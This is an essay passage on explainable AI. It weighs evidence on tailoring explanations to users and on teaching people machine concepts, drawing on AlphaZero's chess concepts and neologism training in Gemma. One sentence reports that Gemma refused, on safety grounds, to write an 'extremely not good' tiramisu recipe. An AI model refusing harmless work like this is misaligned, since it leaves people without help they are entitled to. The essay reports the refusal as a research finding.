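### Age, personality and experience

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) provides the best case against personalising explanations, because the study tested participants' understanding as well as their feelings. The 149 online participants had 20 minutes to check comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each classification. In one comment, one swear word had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants then answered 12 questions about the system, worth up to 15 points.

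| Characteristic | Difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| Age | About 0.65 points lower for every ten years |
| Openness to new ideas | About 0.5 points lower for each step on a seven-point scale |
| Experience with AI, gender, four other personality traits | No clear difference |

On these figures, a typical 56-year-old would score about two points lower than a typical 26-year-old. The effect of openness may be due to chance, since Nimmo and colleagues tested eight characteristics against four outcomes, making 32 comparisons. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be much more alike than different, and question whether it is worth personalising explanations to such fine details.

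This is a good reason not to give introverts and extroverts different letters about their loans. It is weaker evidence about experience, because 95% of participants rated their own experience between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey of people who worked with machine learning covered a much wider range of experience, and experience did matter in that survey. The task may also have made a difference, since most adults can see why a swear word would make a comment toxic, but reading a SHAP chart takes training.

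The study also gave everyone the same kind of explanation, so it could show that some people understood it less well, but not that they would have done better with another kind. Older participants, for example, might have scored lower with any explanation. If two groups scored similarly, that doesn't show that the explanation suited both, since it could have been equally bad for both.

In the study by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of how well they understood the system had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014). Trust correlated with these ratings (0.20) but not with the scores (0.03). In the survey about charts, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the chart survey rated their understanding of the same charts they were tested on, while Nimmo and colleagues asked for one overall rating of a whole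 system. A study that compares audiences only by their ratings may be comparing their confidence rather than their understanding.

### Explanations fitted to the individual

None of these experiments adapted an explanation to the person who received it. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, come closer, because they compared how people value different styles of explanation. One of their scenarios concerns Jane, a 67-year-old retired woman who asks a chatbot why a bank has refused her a loan. The chatbot could answer in six ways:

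- list all the factors in the decision;
- say how her own record would have to differ;
- compare her with someone whom the bank approved;
- compare her with herself at an earlier time, when she would have got the loan;
- compare her briefly with someone else whom the bank refused;
- make the same comparison in full.

Ahn and Alikhani found that people did not, in general, most prefer explanations that contrast one outcome with another, or find them most understandable, although theorists often recommend them. The styles people valued depended on the situation, how much mental effort they were making and their own characteristics. Participants rated explanations of imaginary decisions, and such ratings don't measure whether anyone drew more correct conclusions about a model.

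Giving people the explanations they like can be risky. Ahn and Alikhani suggest that a short explanation satisfies people more when the few factors it mentions match what they already believed. For example, if the applicant born abroad already blamed her debt, the bank's letter would have satisfied her while misleading her. It is safe to fit an explanation to what people know, but fitting it to their opinions about the model may confirm their mistakes.

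Tailoring explanations to people doesn't always make them rely too much on a model. Ahn and Alikhani cite an experiment in which people who helped shape the explanations were less likely to rely on the system when they shouldn't. They also cite research on medical diagnosis in which complete but untailored explanations led to too much reliance. The experiment is encouraging, but people may have become more cautious because helping to shape the explanations made them pay attention, rather than because the explanations suited them better.

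Language models make it much easier to write a separate explanation for each person. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies how explanations that language models wrote to accompany visualisations affect perceived understanding and perceived trust. Higher ratings on these measures wouldn't establish that people had understood more, because felt and actual understanding were only weakly related in Nimmo and colleagues' experiment. They also wouldn't show that fitting the explanations to each reader had raised the ratings, because a language model can write a clearer text without knowing anything about the reader.

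TalkToModel, a system that Slack and colleagues described in 2023, lets people question a model in ordinary language. Suppose the applicant asks such a system whether a debt of 42 would be low enough and gets the right answer. The answer is useful, but if she has to ask again about a debt of 43, she is in the same position as someone who runs the model for every question. To find out what she has understood, researchers would have to end the conversation and give her new cases.

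A good experiment on fitted explanations would need three groups: one given a standard explanation, one given explanations fitted to them, and one given explanations fitted to somebody else. If the second and third groups did equally well, fitting the explanation to the person would have added nothing, even if both groups did better than the first. The studies of fitting described here show that different people value different explanations and that involving them can reduce misplaced reliance, but not that fitted explanations produce better understanding.

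### Which differences matter?

A person's question, concepts, skill, time and purpose can all vary separately, and the evidence for their importance is of very different kinds.

The applicant needs a different answer when she compares herself with her colleague instead of her sister, so we don't need an experiment to show that the question matters. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that a system which always lists the most important factors may not help someone interested in a factor that isn't on the list. An interactive system can let them ask about it.

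Sokol and Flach distinguish knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the model's subject. A person can have one without the other. A stroke specialist, for example, may know nothing about SHAP, so calling someone an expert isn't enough to tell which explanation they can follow. The experiments with AI students and data scientists concern only knowledge of machine learning.

**Skill.** Experience with machine learning was associated with better chart reading in the survey of 197 people, but not with higher scores among Nimmo and colleagues' lay participants. Experience seems to matter when the explanation is in a technical format.

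The explanation a person needs can depend on how much time they have. *Explainable AI in medicine* (Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary stroke patient. When he arrives at the hospital, his neurologist may only be able to use a short phrase, because reading more would delay treatment. Once he is recovering, the explanation can be longer and more complete. The same neurologist treats him both times, so the example doesn't depend on differences between people. The argument is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result.

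**Purpose.** *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to recognise a cyclist. The driver needs to know only this, so that she can take over. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of how the car's systems reached their decisions. Here too the difference comes from the situation, because an engineer driving home from work needs the same warning as any other driver. Ehsan and colleagues' participants also differed in purpose. Many AI students valued the numbers because they hoped to use them to repair the robot, while people without an AI background valued announcements as confirmation that the robot was doing what it said.

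A person's question, available time and purpose can all change within a day, while age and personality hardly change. Nimmo and colleagues may have found such small effects partly because they measured lasting characteristics but gave everyone the same task and the same amount of time. If the situation matters most, a bank would do better to ask the applicant what she wants to know than to build a profile of her.

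### Would a few standard explanations be enough?

The evidence is compatible with a few standard explanations serving nearly everyone. In Ehsan and colleagues' experiment, both groups ranked plain reasons at or near the top. Nimmo and colleagues found only small differences among lay people, and in the survey about charts, one type gave better results than the other across a group with varied experience. None of these studies found that one explanation led to more correct inferences than another in one group but fewer in a different group.

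This is partly because none of the experiments was well suited to showing that different people need different explanations. Two of the experiments that compared styles of explanation measured only rankings or ratings, and the one that tested lay people's understanding used only one style. For lay people with the same question and purpose, it is reasonable to start with a single explanation that does well in tests. The results don't support doing the same for people with different purposes, or for readers who lack the concepts the explanation uses.

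Having few versions is also more practical. If the bank adapted its letter to five yes-or-no characteristics, it would have 2⁵ = 32 versions. Testing each on 100 people would take 3,200 participants, and errors in the rarer versions could go unnoticed. The bank could instead write three letters, for people who want to know what to change, whether the bank made a mistake, or whether it treated them unfairly. Testing these would take 300 participants, and applicants could choose the letter that fits their question. To choose the letter about unfair treatment, the applicant born abroad would have to know that it was a possibility, so the bank should offer her all three.

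## What if the person lacks the concepts the model uses?

Offering the applicant a choice of three letters helps only if at least one uses concepts she has. Suppose the bank's next model rejects her application because of a pattern across 300 facts about her spending, and nobody has a word for the pattern. The bank can give a rough description in familiar words, though it will be partly false, or it can try to teach her the concept.

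### Shared, learnable and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set up the problem with two sets. *C*ₘ contains the concepts that the machine uses, and *C*ₕ contains those that the human interpreter understands. A concept in *C*ₘ can then stand in one of three relations to the interpreter:

- **Shared.** It is in both sets, as income and debt are for the applicant.
- **Learnable.** It is only in *C*ₘ, but she could acquire it with effort or a good explanation. The variable *v*, which combines income and debt, is like this for her.
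- **Alien.** It is only in *C*ₘ, and no human could ever grasp it.

Some concepts that a person and a model seem to share may differ between them. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect such a unit to differ systematically from the human notion of sentiment. They would label it "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that it only overlaps with the human concept.

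It also matters whose concepts *C*ₕ contains. It includes *v* if it covers everything that any human knows, because the bank's analysts use *v* every day, but not if it covers only what the applicant knows. Most of the concepts she lacks are probably ones that other people already know, so somebody could teach them to her in the ordinary way.

"Understandable to this person" therefore has no definite meaning until we say how much she may learn first:

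| Learning allowed | Example of what becomes understandable |
| --- | --- |
| None | The bank's rule in terms of income and debt |
| A few minutes | The same rule in terms of *v* |
| A school course | The adding network's method, for someone who never learned trigonometry |
| Many years | Some of the plans of a chess program that beats every human |

Two people who disagree about whether a model is understandable may be thinking of different rows of the table. The last row is the most surprising, and only one study supports it.

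### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

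They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning it is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, they test whether one agent can teach it to another and so help the other with a task. The agent being taught may be a machine, so a concept could meet this definition even if no human could learn it.

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through it, did the same with grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the network's activity covered in each case. In two of the late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions. This suggests that its play contains patterns that human play doesn't, though a direction in a network's activity doesn't necessarily correspond to a concept.

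The search for concepts then went like this:

1. Take a position and the line of play that AlphaZero's search likes best.
2. Pick out worse lines that the search also considered.
3. Record the network's activity, a long list of numbers, at each step of every line. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the activity at step *t* of the best line and *z*⁻ₜ for the activity at step *t* of a worse one.
4. Find a list of weights *v* (no relation to the bank's *v*) that gives the best line at least as high a weighted total as the worse ones at every step, with as little weight as possible overall.

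In symbols, step 4 is

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 5, 0) in the best line, and (1, 5, 1) and then (1, 6, 2) in a worse one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the formula, because they give totals of 2 and 3 for the best line and 1 and 1 for the other. The concept would be whatever the first number measures. Weights of all zeros would also satisfy the formula, so one has to exclude them. Schut and colleagues also allow for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, by reversing the inequality.

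Most of the weights that come out of this are useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The teachability filter tested each concept on another AI system that did not already have it, and kept the concept only if seeing example positions helped that system play such positions. The novelty filter kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones. In the earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed a further 27.1%. If the second figure refers to the candidates that were left, only 17 or 18 in every 1,000 survived both.

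One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king. Most strong players would take a pawn with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

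For this reason the researchers taught with examples instead of definitions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, first tried to solve puzzles that called for the concepts. They then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried to solve more puzzles. A solution counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four did better after the teaching, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

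#### How much four players can show

Schut and colleagues call their test with grandmasters preliminary and small in scale. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, there would still have been a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. If a phase had a dozen puzzles, a single lucky move would add 8 percentage points to a player's score. All four players saw AlphaZero's moves, so there was no comparison group to measure how much grandmasters improve just by doing more puzzles of the same type.

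It is also unclear whether the players learned the particular concepts or a more general lesson, such as "when the attack looks obvious, consider the quiet move". Researchers could find out by teaching players one concept and testing them on another. If the players improved as much on the untaught concept as on the taught one, they had learned something more general.

Even if the teaching worked exactly as intended, the concepts had already passed a test of teachability, so the result doesn't show that machine concepts in general are teachable. Discarding 97.6% of the candidates doesn't show that most machine concepts are alien either, because many of those candidates may have been noise that no system could have used. The test was also run on a machine, so it may have kept concepts that people can't learn and discarded some that they can.

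The concepts that survived also have familiar parts. Schut and colleagues report that these concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, and conjecture that fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions hold human players back. Similarly, the applicant can learn *v* because she already knows what income and debt are. Teaching a concept with no familiar parts would be a much harder test, and so would teaching someone who isn't one of the best players alive. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the new concepts were more likely to fall within the players' zone of proximal development, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a person can learn with guidance.

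### New words for machine concepts

Chess grandmasters have spent their lives learning patterns from board positions, but people in other fields may need a word for a new concept before they can discuss it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should coin words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in existing words may always be possible, but they ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". If a concept takes 2,000 characters to describe, mentioning it 100 times without a word for it takes 200,000 characters. With a five-letter word, the definition takes 2,000 characters and the mentions take 500. Someone who needs the concept only once, such as the applicant, saves nothing. New words are much more useful to analysts,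 regulators and researchers, who will keep discussing the model.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method adds a made-up word with its own list, puts the word into prompts, and adjusts only that list until the model responds to the word as they want. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In one experiment, researchers taught Gemma, a language model from Google, a new word for the human concept of variety. They repeatedly asked the model to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random would have a 69% chance, or 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, of hitting a given number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses far more varied.

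The experiment in the other direction matters more here. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several responses to each of many requests and score them itself. They then trained a new word, "good" with a subscript M, on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The gap is modest, partly because Gemma gives almost everything a 4. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits with refusals often being among its lowest-scoring responses.

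A person would need more than the word alone to learn something from that refusal. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish being able to refer to a concept from understanding it. If the bank wrote to the applicant that her "blen" was too high, she would have a name for the problem but wouldn't know what it meant. She could begin to learn if the bank also showed her 20 customers with high blen and 20 with low, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles.

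#### Asking the model what the word means

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) try the quicker approach of asking the model. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers, and asked a later version of Gemma to describe each word or list synonyms. To check the replies, they put each description or synonym into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. In the table, 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means its behaviour differed from usual as much as the training examples did.

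| Concept | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did surprisingly well, given that the training included no definitions of the words. But the test measures whether a description works on the model, and a description can work without informing a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one it offered was "lack". Few people would know how to give "a lack answer". When asked for one, Gemma shortened its answers from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini, a larger Google model, went from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

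Testing whether a description helps people would require showing it to them and asking which responses the new word would produce. People also already had all seven concepts, so the descriptions could be checked, but concepts that people lack remained untested. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to this in a further experiment, where they trained a word for "responses that a stronger model would consider more probable", a property that nobody could easily recognise by reading. The word gave them some control over this property, whereas putting examples in the prompt generally didn't. But they had passed the concept from one model to another without any person learning it.

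#### Communication in both directions

Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. He proposes using the model's own representations to teach the interpreter new concepts, and analyses two ways of doing so, "Pre-Explanation Learning" and "Mechanistic Socratic Explanation". Their names suggest that the teaching comes before the explanation in the first and is part of a dialogue in the second. He therefore describes interpretability as communication in both directions between the model and the interpreter.

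The second direction, which is easy to overlook, starts from the person's own concept. The applicant may think of herself as careful with money and want to know whether that affected the decision. The model has no such variable, but someone at the bank could ask her what she means, find customers who fit her description, and compare their scores with those of similar customers who don't. She would then get an answer in her own terms without learning any machine concept. The answer would be only as good as the match between her idea and the chosen customers, but for a person with one question, this is often a better use of an hour than a lesson on blen.

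### Could people understand everything that matters in a model?

If important machine concepts were alien, neither teaching nor new words would help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this isn't so. It has two forms, both about intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class":

- **Strong.** Humans can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of such an intelligence.
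- **Weak.** Humans can understand most of its important behaviour.

The strong form allows people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either form. They ask others to define the terms, especially "explanatory complexity class", and then to prove or refute the conjecture. Until somebody defines that term, the strong form is hard to test, because if every attempt to understand a model failed, a defender could say that the model belonged to a different class.

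The most ambitious argument that a person could understand any concept a model uses is an analogy that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds that can explain things are similarly universal, so that each can understand whatever any other can. But the analogy is weak, because a person can carry out all of a model's steps without understanding what they achieve.

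The concepts that humans and machines already share provide better evidence. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the values of many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's activity, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play or represent positions as humans do. If humans and the network arrived at the same concepts independently, perhaps the game itself makes those concepts useful, and the same could be true in other domains. However, finding a human concept in the network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it, and we can learn little from a large overlap about the concepts they don't share.

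Interpretability research offers a more specific reason for hope. The networks that multiply with remainders looked strange until researchers found that they could be described as adding exponents. Other machine concepts may also look alien only because no one has found the right description yet. But mathematicians had understood exponents for centuries, and other networks may not use anything so well known.

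However, nearly all possible concepts are too complicated to put into a sentence. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about a person can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A yes-or-no concept based on these facts assigns "yes" or "no" to each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such concepts. At eight bits per character, there are only 2⁸⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, so strings of that length can define at most one in 2²²⁴ of these concepts.

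Optimists can answer that networks don't pick concepts at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network handles new inputs well only because it has learned regularities in the world, and a regularity by definition has a shorter description than the data. This is a good reply to the count, but the shorter description may still be a million characters long, which a model can store in its weights but a person can't hold in her head. She could use tools to look things up in it, but she still wouldn't grasp the concept.

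Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as models improve, though some people expect it to close by itself. Models have become better at using human concepts as they approached human performance, but a system that surpasses people must do something people don't yet know how to do. Hewitt and colleagues mention a famous move by DeepMind's AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised top players and AlphaGo won the game, but they say people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody can yet follow.

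The weak form of the principle seems more plausible than the strong one because it allows for some alien concepts. But it covers only the model's "most important behaviour", which may not help a particular person. If people could understand 95% of the bank's decisions and the applicant's refusal was among the other 5%, the weak form would be true, but she would still have no explanation.

### Twenty years of training

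Suppose the strong form of the principle is true, and the applicant could understand the bank's model after 20 years of study. It seems absurd to say that the bank has therefore given her an understandable explanation. One could object that by then she will no longer be the inquirer who asked. She will have the same name and memories, but most of what made her that particular inquirer will have changed.

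Taken strictly, this argument proves too much. Learning *v* takes the applicant only a minute, but it also changes her concepts. If any change in her concepts made her a different inquirer, people could understand only explanations that rearranged ideas they already had. The grandmasters would not have understood AlphaZero's plans, since they had to learn new concepts first.

If a person needs training to follow an explanation, what matters seems to be whether she still has her question and her reason for asking it when the training ends. The length of the training can't matter in itself. An applicant who needs a loan this year has no use for an explanation that she can follow only in 20 years, because she will no longer need the loan by then. But suppose a woman's father died after a hospital's model gave him a low priority, and she retrains as a researcher and finds out why 20 years later.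 Her concepts and abilities have changed almost completely, but it would be wrong to say that somebody else had asked the question, because she kept both the question and her reason for asking it.

Sometimes a short lesson in the model's concepts shows a person that her question has no answer. An applicant might ask whether she was refused because of her income or her debt. After an hour with an analyst, she might see that the model never uses either one separately, so her question can't be answered as she asked it. The lesson has helped if she accepts this and asks a better question. But she might stop asking only because the analyst's terms give her no way to express what was bothering her. In that case the lesson hasn't helped, even though she now follows everything the analyst tells her. Asking her to explain what she now knows about her refusal, in the words she used at the start, could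 show which of these happened.

It also matters who has to do the learning. The woman at the hospital chose to put in her 20 years, but loan applicants don't choose the bank's model. If a bank picks a model with thousands of unfamiliar concepts and then tells applicants that anybody could understand it with enough study, it leaves them with work that its own choice created. The bank could instead train a few analysts in the model's concepts and have them answer applicants' questions, or it could use a model that needs fewer new concepts.
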